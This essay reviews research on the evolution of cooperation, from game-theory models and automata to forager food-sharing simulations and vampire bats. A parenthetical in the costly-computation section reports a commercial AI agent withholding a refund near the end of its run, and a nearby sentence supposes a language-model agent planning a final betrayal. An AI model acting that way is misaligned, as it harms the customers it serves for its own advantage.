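Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen showed in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that when w is high enough, every equilibrium of the repeated dilemma has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. Neutral stability therefore isn't enough to keep a population where it is. This is true even of a population of defectors. Players who defect first but copy any cooperation they meet earn the same as everyone else there, so they can drift in, and the next cooperator to appear does well against them.

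Both results concern players who never err. Boyd argued in 1989 that mistakes can make evolutionary stability possible again, because they bring every part of a strategy into use. Win-stay, lose-shift can then do strictly better than any rare alternative if w is above its threshold. But constant defection can also be strictly stable. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) found that when players take turns to move and sometimes err, some populations settle on constant defection and others on Grim, which never cooperates again after a defection. The rest reach a cooperative mixture dominated by a strategy that retaliates once and then tries to make peace. This mixture can last even if none of its members is stable alone.

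The outcome depends a good deal on the modeller's choices. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, could move populations between cooperation and defection by changing the mutation rate, the replacement rate or how much players remembered. Glynatsi (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, found that remembering more of the partner's moves raised average cooperation, but not among strategies that only counted how often the partner had cooperated. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, concluded that changing any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome. Simulations can show that lasting cooperation is possible among selfish replicators, but any figure for how long it lasts applies only to the parameters used.

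### Extortion

A player can also exploit a partner without ending cooperation altogether. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson found strategies that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the partner does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because they are derived by setting a determinant to zero.

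One example cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only it defected, and never after mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, its average score exceeds 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does. The partner can therefore raise its score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. The partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it about 1.91 points a round while the extortioner gets 3.73. A partner who learns by trial and error, without knowing the extortioner's strategy, may also end up cooperating every time.

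Extortion is much less successful in a population. When two extortioners meet, each one's surplus over 1 point must be three times the other's. That is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each gets 1. An unconditional cooperator among them gets 1.91, so it can spread even though it scores less than its partner in every game.

In *From extortion to generosity* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin identified generous zero-determinant strategies that do succeed under selection. A player using one accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation. In all but the smallest populations, these strategies resist replacement and can displace uncooperative ones. This is compatible with Press and Dyson's result, which is about who wins within a pair rather than which strategies spread through a population. Extortion can still harm a player who can't change partners if the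 extortioner doesn't have to compete with copies of itself.

*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) compared 164 strategies, including zero-determinant ones, by calculating how likely each was to take over a population playing another. The best invaders were strategies the researchers had trained to maximize total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that lets a strategy recognize copies of itself.

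### Treating different opponents differently

Recognition plays a larger part in Morozov and Feigel (2026), *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*. They report high levels of cooperation, and require only that an agent's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent and that agents recognize opponents consistently over several encounters. They do not assume genetic relatedness, population structure or explicit reciprocity, which are among the usual explanations for cooperation. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, lists kin selection, direct and indirect reciprocity, networks and competition between groups.

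Morozov explained the idea in a Nautilus interview, *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All* (2026), using a game in which two cooperators get 10 points each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 20 while the cooperator loses 10. This is the donation game with b = 20 and c = 10. If each agent has a single probability of cooperating with everyone, lowering it saves the agent points without changing how others treat it. Simulated populations of such agents collapse into defection in about 500 generations.

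When the probability depends on the opponent's group, a group whose members help each other earns 10 points from each internal meeting, and it has more of those meetings as it grows. A group that outsiders happen to treat well can also spread very fast. But if its own members don't cooperate with each other, the society collapses once the group has taken over, because no outsiders are left to help it. Even a dominant group whose members cooperate doesn't last forever. Morozov describes long plateaus that end when a new mutant outcompetes the dominant group, followed by a chaotic transition and another plateau.

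That claim is more modest than some of the publicity suggests. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought*, describes cooperative communities as remarkably resilient, but one of the two populations in its illustration collapses into selfishness within 2,000 generations.

The model also may not fully escape the older explanations. By Morozov's account, the members of a dominant group are all the same, so when they help each other they are helping copies of themselves. The model doesn't assume relatedness, but the effect is close to that of favouring relatives. Recognition also has to be hard to fake, because a defector that looked like a member of the dominant group would collect help and give none. Morozov leaves such deception for future research, though it seems the obvious way for selfishness to return.

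### Selection for wanting to cooperate

These strategies are rules for choosing moves and don't involve caring about anyone. Selection can also act on what agents want. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study this, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. Each agent does whatever best satisfies its preferences, which may include concern for others, but how many offspring it has depends only on the points it earns. The modeller can then see whether agents who care about others die out.

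Selfish players don't always earn more points than players who care about something besides points. Suppose that one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying, with the standard payoffs. A selfish second player defects whatever the first player did, so a first player who knows this defects too, and both get 1. If the second player wants to repay cooperation, and the first player can see that, both cooperate and get 3.

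Concern for the other player has to be conditional. Someone who always values the other player's points at more than two-thirds of their own will cooperate even after a defection. A first player who sees this can defect and take 5, leaving the altruist with 0. Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan's *Preference Evolution and Reciprocity* (2001) showed that people who value the payoffs of sufficiently altruistic partners, but would rather see selfish ones do badly, can invade a selfish population.

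How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on whether others can see what an agent wants. If first players can't tell the types apart, they cooperate as long as more than a third of second players reciprocate. At exactly a third, the expected payoff from cooperating (3 × 1/3) equals the payoff of 1 from not cooperating. When first players cooperate, selfish second players get 5 and reciprocators get 3, so selfishness spreads until first players stop cooperating. Agents don't need reputations if their preferences are visible, but this is a strong assumption because every selfish agent would gain by imitating the signs of a conscience.

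Inference from behaviour may partly replace direct visibility. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes an agent that watches what other players do and values their payoffs only to the extent that it believes they are cooperating in the same way. In an evolutionary competition, it beat existing automata, the simple rule-following strategies from earlier work. The modellers built in the agent's concern for others, so the result is evidence that such concern can spread, but not that it would arise unaided.

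This approach offers a third possibility besides deriving cooperation from self-interest and assuming it. The agents value cooperation, so their choices aren't self-interested, but nobody gave them that value by hand. It spread because those who had it earned more. (Developers and markets also select among AI systems, by different criteria.)

### Do people have such preferences?

People often cooperate in anonymous experiments with strangers they will never meet again, and researchers disagree about why. Aeon's *We cooperate to survive. But, if no one's looking, we compete* discusses a study that used the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish responder would accept any positive sum, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. Average offers across the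 societies ranged from about 26 to 58 per cent of the money.

Generous offers are weak evidence of generosity, since a selfish proposer might fear refusal. Costly refusals are better evidence that people care about more than money. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, provides similar evidence. In their experiment, participants paid to punish people who had contributed little to a common fund, even though they would never share a group with those people again. Fehr and others infer that many people have a real preference for cooperating with cooperators and punishing those who don't cooperate.

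Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues think that some of this cooperation comes from confusion. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), they had people play with computers, so participants had no reason to care about their partners' welfare. Participants still fell into the same types as with human partners, including "conditional cooperators" who matched the computers' contributions, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. Such confusion is a serious problem for experiments that infer preferences from contributions alone. It is less of a problem for refusals in the ultimatum game, where the responder only has to understand that refusing an offer means getting no money.

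Another explanation is that the motive is real but results from repeated meetings. Andrew Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that people can rarely be certain that they won't see someone again, and that mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting loses more than the opposite mistake. With b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and a partner who plays tit for tat, cooperating earns 20 points and constant defection earns 3 if the relationship continues. If it doesn't, defecting earns only 1 point more than cooperating. Cooperation is therefore better on average whenever the chance of a continuing relationship is above 1/18, or about 6 per cent. Selection could therefore produce people who help a stranger even when they believe, correctly, that the two will never meet again. On this account, direct reciprocity is enough to explain the preference, without the competition between groups that some supporters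 of Fehr's view invoke.

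## Players with limited memory in a game with a known end

Delton's explanation of why people help strangers depends on the fact that nobody can be sure a meeting is the last. But some relationships have a last round that both sides know in advance, as in a fixed-term contract or the 200-move games of Axelrod's first tournament. Selfish players who reason perfectly defect throughout such a game, but players with limited memory can do better.

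### Working backwards from the last round

Suppose two players know they will play exactly 50 rounds. Nothing follows round 50, so it is a one-shot dilemma and both defect. In round 49, each knows the other will defect in round 50 whatever happens now. Cooperating would gain them nothing later, so both defect in round 49 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with 50 points, but would have earned 150 if both had cooperated throughout.

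The argument assumes a lot about what players believe. In round 1, each must expect the other to reason correctly in round 2 about round 3, and so on to the end. The same result follows without that assumption. If a Nash equilibrium included cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player cooperated. That player could gain at least a point by defecting in that round, and would lose nothing afterwards because the partner was already going to defect in every later round. So no Nash equilibrium includes cooperation. Yet people in experiments do cooperate to some extent, as Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, a survey of work on players with limited memory.

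Selection can produce the same unravelling among players who don't reason at all. In a population playing tit for tat, a variant that defects only in round 50 earns 2 extra points per game and spreads. Once it is common, a variant that defects in the last two rounds does even better. In *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar simulated populations playing a game of fixed length and found that exploitation eventually eliminates cooperation, though partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first. He attributes the success of cooperation in Axelrod's simulation to its limited set of strategies.

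### Machines that cannot count to the end

A player who wants to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect in the 50th has to know when round 50 arrives. Game theorists study this requirement by treating players as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit for tat needs two states:

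| State | Move | Next state if partner cooperates | Next state if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The machine's only memory is its current state. If its partner always cooperates, a machine needs 50 states to defect for the first time in round 50. To cooperate through the first 49 rounds with fewer states, it would have to return to an earlier cooperating state, and it would then repeat the same loop and never defect.

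If T is 4, tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever both machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on work by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, gives this range, but it is wrong for the standard T of 5. In a seven-round game, a three-state machine can then play C, C, D, C, C, C, D against tit for tat and earn 22 points, one more than by cooperating throughout. It counts two rounds, defects, and uses tit for tat's retaliation as the signal to start counting again. The early defection loses it one point overall, but the last one gains it two. With the standard payoffs, 25 states are enough to cheat in this way over 50 rounds, so tit for tat is an equilibrium only if machines have 24 or fewer.

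Abraham Neyman proved a much more general result in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let N be the number of rounds and k any positive whole number. If N is large enough and the limit on each machine's states is between N^(1/k) and N^k, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. The players choose their machines at random from a set. With k = 10, each player averages at least 2.9 points a round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the limit on states could be anywhere from 2 to 10³⁰, if 1,000 rounds is long enough. The theorem doesn't specify how many rounds are needed.

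A machine with 10³⁰ states could easily count to 1,000, so a lack of states can't be the whole explanation. The construction in the slides prevents such machines from counting by giving them something else to remember. Each player opens with a random sequence of moves, called its "business card". The players then spend a few rounds evening out their scores. After that, they alternate between long stretches of cooperation and short tests in which each plays back a combination of the two cards. A wrong move leads to permanent defection.

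To pass the tests, a machine needs separate states for every card its partner might have played. There are 1,024 possible ten-move cards, so a machine with a million states has fewer than 1,000 for each, which is too few to count 1,000 rounds as well. The full proof also has to rule out cleverer ways of saving states. Each extra move doubles the number of possible cards, so even a card short enough to be tested in a few of the rounds can use up the states of a very large machine.

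This stops working when the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because the card would then have to be about as long as the game. Neyman's survey includes a theorem that machines this large have the same equilibrium payoffs as players with no limits, so they defect throughout. For 50 rounds, about 10¹⁵ states are enough to carry out any strategy. His later paper, *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, shows that cooperation is still possible when just one of the two machines stays below exponential size. An unlimited partner would still defect in the last round, but over a long game that hardly changes the average payoff.

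Like the folk theorem, these results don't show which equilibrium players would reach, and permanent defection is still an equilibrium for machines of any size. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation among automata usually depends on a pattern so complex that following it uses all of a machine's computing power, and that any noise would make the cooperation collapse. This is a serious problem for the business cards, since one slip during a test would end cooperation for good. Small machines playing tit for tat don't need the cards, but mistakes cause them the trouble described earlier.

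### When every state costs something

Neyman limited the size of players' machines but gave players no reason to prefer a smaller machine within that limit. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) instead assumed that players choose the machine with fewer states when two machines earn the same average score, counting every state a machine keeps, even those it doesn't use. He also assumed that the game never ends, which should make cooperation easier.

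Under these assumptions, tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium. When two tit-for-tat machines meet, both stay in state 1 forever, so either player can delete state 2 and save the fee without losing any points. The remaining machine always cooperates, so its partner can then earn 5 points a round by always defecting. Grim, which never forgives a defection, fails for the same reason. The threat of retaliation prevents defection, so the players never carry it out, and each can save the fee by dropping it. Rubinstein compares such unused threats to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

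A machine can keep a threat if it also needs the threatening state for something else. Suppose two players take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects. Each machine has a state for giving and a state for taking, and leaves the taking state only after its partner has cooperated. If the partner refuses to give, the machine stays in the taking state, so the punishment requires no extra states. Each player averages 2.5 points, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Rubinstein showed that the only outcomes that last are permanent defection and exchanges of this kind, including unequal ones.

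His result depends partly on letting players replace their machines during the game. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied players who choose a machine once, at the start. These players can again reach full cooperation if they first punish each other. For example, each machine could defect in the first two rounds, cooperate from then on, and return to the beginning if its partner ever defects. Neither player can delete the punishing states, because its machine needs them for the opening. Defecting later earns 5 points and then 1 in each of the next two rounds, for a total of 7, while cooperating in those three rounds earns 9.

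If the players could change machines after round 2, each would delete the opening states, which would remove the threat. So cooperation survives a small penalty for memory only if players can commit to keeping memory that they no longer expect to use.

Even with fixed machines, the charge rules out many of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. Play can mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or it can mix the two one-sided outcomes, but it can't mix outcomes from both pairs. This is because a player who repeats a move while the other player changes theirs can reduce the charge by using one state for both rounds and leaving it based on the other player's move.

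Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that this restriction disappears if each state reduces a player's payoff by some amount, however small, and players can choose their machines at random. They noted that Rubinstein's players would accept a hugely complex machine to earn one cent more. Under the new assumptions, as the reduction per state approaches zero, any average payoffs that give each player more than they can secure alone are again possible. The players still have to begin with a round of punishments.

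A simulation of finitely repeated games supports the idea that the type of penalty matters. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, automata evolving from a hostile population came to cooperate. Cooperation broke down under a penalty for machine size, but a penalty for switching states often did not harm it. One likely reason is that two cooperating tit-for-tat machines never switch states, so only the size penalty favors machines that drop retaliation.

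### Paying to keep count

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also subtract from a player's payoff for computation, but in their example this supports cooperation. Their *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) treats tit for tat as needing no memory, because the player only has to copy the opponent's previous move. A player who wants to defect in the last round has to keep track of the round number, which requires memory.

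Suppose that the game has 50 rounds and a point in each round is worth 0.9 times as much as a point in the round before. This factor, called the discount factor, represents impatience here, since the players know the game will last all 50 rounds. Defecting in round 50 gains 5 − 3 = 2 points. At the start of the game, that gain is worth only

2 × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.01.

If counting rounds lowers a player's payoff by more than about 0.01 points, counting isn't worthwhile, and tit for tat is the best reply to itself. Any penalty for counting is enough if the game is long enough. With a penalty of 0.001 points, for instance, the game has to last at least 74 rounds. This result depends on discounting, which shrinks the gain from defecting in the last round as the game gets longer. Without discounting, that gain would be 2 points however long the game, and only a penalty of at least 2 points would prevent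 the defection.

Only one of the players needs to face the charge. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) describes an equilibrium in which the player who pays for memory uses tit for tat, while the other, whose memory is free, cooperates until the last round and then defects. The first player may know that this will happen. But preparing for it by defecting in rounds 49 and 50 would gain less than 0.02 at the start of the game, so a charge of 0.02 is enough to make it unprofitable. They therefore cooperate for 49 rounds, and the player with free memory takes the final gain. (The end of a run creates the same temptation for an AI agent, and one commercial agent withheld a refund near the end of its run.)

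The later *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) presents charging for memory as an explanation of why tit for tat does so well in practice. But the explanation requires retaliation to carry no charge. In Rubinstein's model, tit for tat has two states and a machine that always cooperates has one. If Halpern and Pass charged even slightly for responding to the partner's last move, a player facing tit for tat could save that charge by always cooperating, and tit for tat would again stop being an equilibrium. Limits on memory therefore help cooperation when they stop players from counting to the end, but hurt it when they remove the ability to punish. Which effect is stronger depends on what the players are charged for. For example, a language-model agent charged for every token, or fragment of text, might save money by not planning a final betrayal or by not checking whether its partner has cheated.

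Players may also be limited in how reliably they choose the better option. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and the Evolutionary Origins of Zero-Sum Norms*, modelled agents who choose between two options with odds of e^(λd) to 1, where d is how much better the first option is and λ measures precision. When λ is 0, they choose at random. When λ is 2.5, the odds of choosing an option that is better by 1 are about 12 to 1. Cooperation and welfare were highest at about this level of precision and lower among much more precise agents. There is no known last round, so the less precise agents didn't do better by failing to time a final defection. The agents can also change which game they play, and Mengesha and colleagues attribute the result to very precise agents optimizing within each game, which makes it harder for a population playing many different games to coordinate. This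 is a separate reason to doubt that more rationality always helps, though it applies only to a particular model.

### A small chance of facing a reciprocator

Players with unlimited memory can also cooperate in a game with a known end if they are unsure about each other. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). Backward induction assumes that each player knows the other is rational and selfish. Kreps and his colleagues instead assumed a small chance that the partner plays tit for tat.

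Let that chance be p, and suppose that all selfish players defect throughout a 50-round game. Row could do the same, or it could cooperate until its partner defects and then defect for the rest of the game, with a defection in round 50 in any case. Against a selfish partner, cooperating first loses Row 1 point. Against a tit-for-tat player, it earns 49 × 3 + 5 = 152 points, while constant defection earns 5 + 49 = 54. Row therefore does better by cooperating first if

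98p > 1 − p,

which means that p has to be above 1/99, or about 1 per cent. Constant defection by all selfish players is then no longer an equilibrium.

The selfish partner now has a reason to cooperate as well. If it defects early, it reveals that it isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both players defect from then on. If it imitates tit for tat, Row keeps cooperating and both earn 3 points a round. The partner benefits from being trusted only while enough rounds remain, so cooperation breaks down near the end. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on p and not on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate in almost every round.

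The small chance must be that the partner is a conditional cooperator. If the partner might instead be someone who always cooperates, Row does best against that type by always defecting, so a selfish partner gains nothing by imitating it. A chance that the partner always defects doesn't help either. Almost everyone in the game may be selfish, but the argument still requires players to believe that someone might reciprocate without calculating when to stop. That belief is reasonable among people, but backward induction still applies in a society made up entirely of selfish, fully rational agents who know this about each other.

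Neyman's players know everything about the game and pursue only their own payoffs, so his explanation relies on limits on their machines rather than on this belief. Both explanations are consistent with people cooperating in games with a known end, so that observation alone isn't enough to choose between them.

Fully rational agents need not be selfish. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models agents who always play an equilibrium of the game as they value it, even in a single round. Each gives some weight δ to its partner's points and 1 − δ to its own. As in other models of the indirect evolutionary approach, selection acts on δ through the points agents earn. Everyone can see everyone else's δ, so the earlier doubt about visible preferences applies here too.

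An agent cooperates with a cooperator if δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and defects against a defector if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S). An agent whose δ lies between these values is a conditional cooperator. A selfish agent and a conditional cooperator defect against each other, but two conditional cooperators can cooperate. Selection can then favour some concern for others among agents who never make reasoning errors.

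Conditional cooperators exist only if T − R is smaller than P − S. In the simulations, with T at 5, cooperation evolved when R was above 4. With the standard payoffs, R is only 3. An agent then needs a δ above 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, but any agent with a δ above 0.2 also cooperates with a defector, so no value of δ makes an agent reciprocate.

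## Sharing food under shortage: a simulated society and the field evidence

Unlike the players in these games, foragers can't go long without food, so a short run of bad luck may kill them. Sharing can protect them much as insurance does, but only if a successful forager brings home enough to keep more than one forager alive.

### Two foragers

Suppose two foragers each need 0.4 units of food to survive the day, and each independently finds one unit with probability 0.5. Without sharing, each survives with probability 0.5. If a forager who finds food always gives half a unit to one who finds none, both survive whenever at least one finds food, which has probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

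If each forager needs 0.6 units, the same habit lowers each one's probability of survival to 0.25. When only one finds food, each ends up with half a unit and both starve, so they survive only when both find food. A smaller gift wouldn't save the other forager either, because one who keeps 0.6 units has only 0.4 left to give.

### A society of 300

Cooperation Under Resource Pressure, a simulation published in 2017, applies similar rules to 300 agents representing hunter-gatherers who cannot store food. In each round, every agent has the same chance of finding one unit of food. An agent that finds food gives a fixed share to one agent that found none, even if this leaves the giver without enough.

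That share is one of two traits that can evolve. The other is a number between −1 and 1 that affects who receives the gift. An agent with a value of 0.7 looks at a small sample of hungry agents and, 70 per cent of the time, picks the one that gives away the largest share. Otherwise it picks at random. With a value of −0.7, it picks the least generous agent 70 per cent of the time.

After ten rounds, each agent compares itself with a few others on how many rounds each had enough food. If any did better, it copies the traits of the one that did best. Each agent also has a 1 per cent chance of adopting random traits. The simulation covered seven chances of finding food, from 0.2 to 0.8, and seven levels of need, from 0.2 to 0.8 units. Each of the 49 combinations ran 30 times, for 5,000 generations.

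In the simulation, when food was easy to find and agents needed little, neither trait had much effect on success, and both drifted slowly. Under moderate stress, agents came to keep what they needed and give away the rest, preferably to other generous agents. This is indirect reciprocity, because givers respond to how the receiver treats everyone. Under high stress, selection favoured giving little, but populations kept moving from one strategy to another.

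Counting how many agents sharing could feed in an average round helps to explain the difference:

| Chance of finding food | Units needed | Agents who find food | Most that sharing could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 240 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 60 | 80 |

The top row has four successful agents for every hungry one. As long as some of them share, even a stingy agent will probably get fed, so generosity brings it little. But under drift, a population that happens to be generous can stay generous for a long time.

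In the middle row, there is only one possible giver for each hungry agent. Some possible givers give nothing and others pick the same receiver, so a hungry agent is much better off if its generosity has led givers to prefer it.

In the bottom row, a successful agent can spare at most 0.3 units, and it takes three such gifts to feed one more agent. Without sharing, an agent has enough food in 2 rounds out of 10 on average. Perfectly coordinated sharing would raise that to about 2.7, but luck alone typically shifts an agent's total by about 1.3 rounds in either direction. An agent that copies its most successful neighbour is therefore mostly copying whichever one was lucky, which probably explains some of the instability.

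The designers identified the regimes by looking at plots of the two traits, so the boundaries between them are approximate.

### What the spare food is worth

The simulation records only whether an agent has enough food, so any surplus is useless to the agent that found it. Because the agent loses nothing by giving the surplus away, this kind of sharing barely counts as cooperation.

People usually have uses for surplus food, such as drying it, trading it or feeding more children. To see how much this matters, take the two foragers who need 0.4 units, and suppose that a lucky one gives a hungry one exactly that amount. As in the simulation, a hungry forager survives and can try again the next day. If a day with enough food is worth 1 and each unit of surplus is worth v, the giver loses 0.4v and the receiver gains 1.

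Suppose also that each forager stops giving for good if the other ever refuses. On any later day, there is a one in four chance that a given forager will need help and a one in four chance that it will have to provide it. With w as the chance that they meet again the next day, giving is worthwhile if

0.4v ≤ (w/(1 − w)) × (1 − 0.4v)/4.

When surplus is worthless, this holds for any w. If v is 1, w has to be at least 0.73, and if v is 2, it has to be at least 0.94. The simulation's result for moderate stress therefore depends heavily on v being zero. (An agent that can always use more would never have a surplus in this sense.)

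The simulation also leaves out death, even though it is about survival. Hungry agents lose a point and carry on, so shortage can't end a relationship by killing one of the partners. Adding death can make sharing easier to sustain. If hunger kills, a lucky forager has a selfish reason to feed its partner, because the partner can feed it on a day when it finds nothing. It can expect three more days of life if it feeds the partner and both go on sharing, but only one if it lets the partner die.

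A more serious problem is that givers can see exactly how generous each hungry agent is. As in the models of visible preferences, no agent can fake generosity, and indirect reciprocity in this simulation depends on that.

Some real sharing rules resemble the one that evolved. Maasai herders in East Africa have partnerships in which people ask for livestock only when they need it, and give only what they can spare. Athena Aktipis and colleagues simulated this practice in 2016 and found that in volatile conditions it worked better than keeping accounts. A herder who insists on repayment will turn away partners with unpaid debts, who are often the ones in most trouble. So tit for tat, which keeps strict accounts, may be a poor guide to how people share when disasters are unpredictable.

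### Other harsh worlds

Other simulations disagree about what happens when conditions get worse, partly because they make conditions worse in different ways.

*Environmental adversity and uncertainty favour cooperation* (Andras, Lazarus and Roberts, 2007) varied how unpredictable food was in a simulated society. Agents moved around a plain and played a prisoner's dilemma with neighbours. Two cooperators split the extra food they produced together, while a defector who met a cooperator took all of it. Agents that couldn't meet their food needs died. The simulation included 20 populations of about 1,500 agents at each of three levels of uncertainty. Among the populations that survived, more uncertainty led to more cooperation.

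The results cover only surviving populations, and extinction may have removed the less cooperative ones. Offspring also started life close to their parents, so cooperators often had relatives as neighbours, which Andras and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the cooperation. Their title also mentions adversity, but the simulation varied only uncertainty. They link the two by arguing separately that small finds are no longer worth the effort in a harsher environment, so the finds that remain worthwhile seem less predictable.

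*Extreme Environments Perpetuate Cooperation* simulates Neolithic households that can store food and need half a unit of it per time step. Patches of land yield between 0.4 and 1 unit in the best periods and between 0 and 0.6 in the worst. The modellers varied how often bad periods came while keeping the average harvest the same. In populations that began half generous and half selfish, long, infrequent bad periods favoured sharing, while short, frequent ones favoured selfishness.

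Storage may explain this. A household can live off its stores through a brief shortage, but a long one uses them up. The effect was modest. In every population that survived, the average chance of agreeing to a request for food ended up between 40 and 60 per cent, even if the households had all started completely generous or completely selfish. When the bad conditions were permanent, every population died out within 2,000 steps. Harvests then averaged about 0.3 units against a need of 0.5, so no way of sharing them could have fed everyone.

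In *Mutual aid*, Delay and Piou (2019) assigned agents to sharing groups instead of letting sharing evolve. They looked for settings in which sharers grew larger than both non-sharers and what they themselves would have reached without sharing, and also became more equal among themselves. No setting with a steady food supply met all three criteria in at least three-quarters of runs. Some settings with seasonal shortages did, but only with 100 or 506 evenly spaced agents. None did with 992 agents on the same land. Sharing became more useful when shortage was seasonal but less useful when crowding caused it.

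They also describe a 2013 simulation by Paul Smaldino and colleagues in which extremely harsh conditions eventually benefited cooperators, but only after doing harm for a long time. That differs from the endless instability among the 300 foragers. A modeller who observes a population soon after conditions worsen may therefore misjudge where it will end up.

### Vampire bats

Common vampire bats face a risk that sharing food can reduce. They live on blood, usually feed alone, and tend to get either a full meal or nothing on a given night. The research blog post *foraging vampire bats can expect big meals or none at all* (2015) reports that about 7 per cent of 340 adults failed to feed on a given night, as did 33 per cent of 258 bats under two years old. A bat starves after about 70 hours without food, so two failed nights in a row can kill it. If failures were independent from night to night,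 about four in five adults would fail to feed two nights in a row within a year.

A vampire bat that has fed can save a hungry one by regurgitating blood for it. Gerald Wilkinson studied this among wild bats in Costa Rica between 1978 and 1983. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984), he concluded that sharing depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity to reciprocate.

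The wild data contain few feedings between unrelated bats. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) reports that mothers fed their pups in 70 per cent of the 110 feedings. Wilkinson knew the relatedness and roosting habits of the bats in another 21 cases. Of these, 16 involved close relatives and only one involved unrelated bats. In all 21, the two bats roosted together more than 60 per cent of the time.

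Wilkinson also tested nine captive bats from two populations, including only one related pair. Each night he kept one bat hungry and then returned it to the others. Twelve of the 13 feedings were between bats from the same population, which had often roosted together. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received food from an unrelated bat that it had fed before, and on four of them it did. That is more often than chance would predict, but six occasions is a very small sample.

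Carter and Wilkinson's *Food sharing in vampire bats* gave stronger evidence from a larger experiment, in a captive colony where related and unrelated bats had lived together for years. The researchers kept 20 bats hungry, one at a time, and observed food sharing on 48 days. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times more important than relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. Unrelated bats made up 64 per cent of the sharing pairs, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship. Givers started more feedings than receivers did, so harassment by hungry bats is unlikely to explain the sharing.

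Carter and Wilkinson later repeated the analysis with better genetic data. On a standardized scale, the coefficient for food received was 0.32, while the coefficient for relatedness was 0.07 and could easily have been due to chance. But the amount one bat gave another correlated only weakly (0.28) with what it had most recently received from that bat, and only after they adjusted for how much the hungry bat received in total. A hungry bat typically received food from about four others. The bats seem to have lasting relationships in which help evens out over time, and they don't take strict turns.

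### The kinship objection

Pairs of bats help each other about equally, but this doesn't prove that either would stop if the other did. Natural selection could also have produced this pattern through relatedness, because a bat that saves a relative helps preserve copies of its own genes. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping can spread if the relatedness between giver and receiver, multiplied by b, is greater than c.

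Carter and Wilkinson discuss a model in which bats feed any hungry roost-mate, related or not. This behavior can evolve if average relatedness in the roost is above 0.05, and estimates for wild roosts range from 0.03 to 0.11. At a relatedness of 0.05, Hamilton's rule requires b to be more than 20 times c, which is possible when the giver is full and the receiver is close to death. On this view, captive bats feed unrelated companions because in the wild a long-term companion is often a relative.

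Wild adult bats favoured their relatives when sharing food, even after Wilkinson took account of how often bats roosted together. This is some evidence against indiscriminate feeding, but it leaves relatedness as an important motive for sharing in the wild.

Experiments that take relatives away are more informative. For *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats*, Carter and Wilkinson fasted each of 14 females six times in a group with 28 possible donors. For part of the experiment, they either removed or fasted each female's previous donors, including 10 close relatives. According to the news report *Study shows vampire bats feed group mates to ensure others will feed* (2015), females that had fed unrelated bats received more food from non-relatives when they needed it. A bat with several unrelated partners can therefore still get food on nights when its relatives are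 also hungry. Selection could produce this habit without any bat planning ahead, although the headline implies that the bats act with that purpose.

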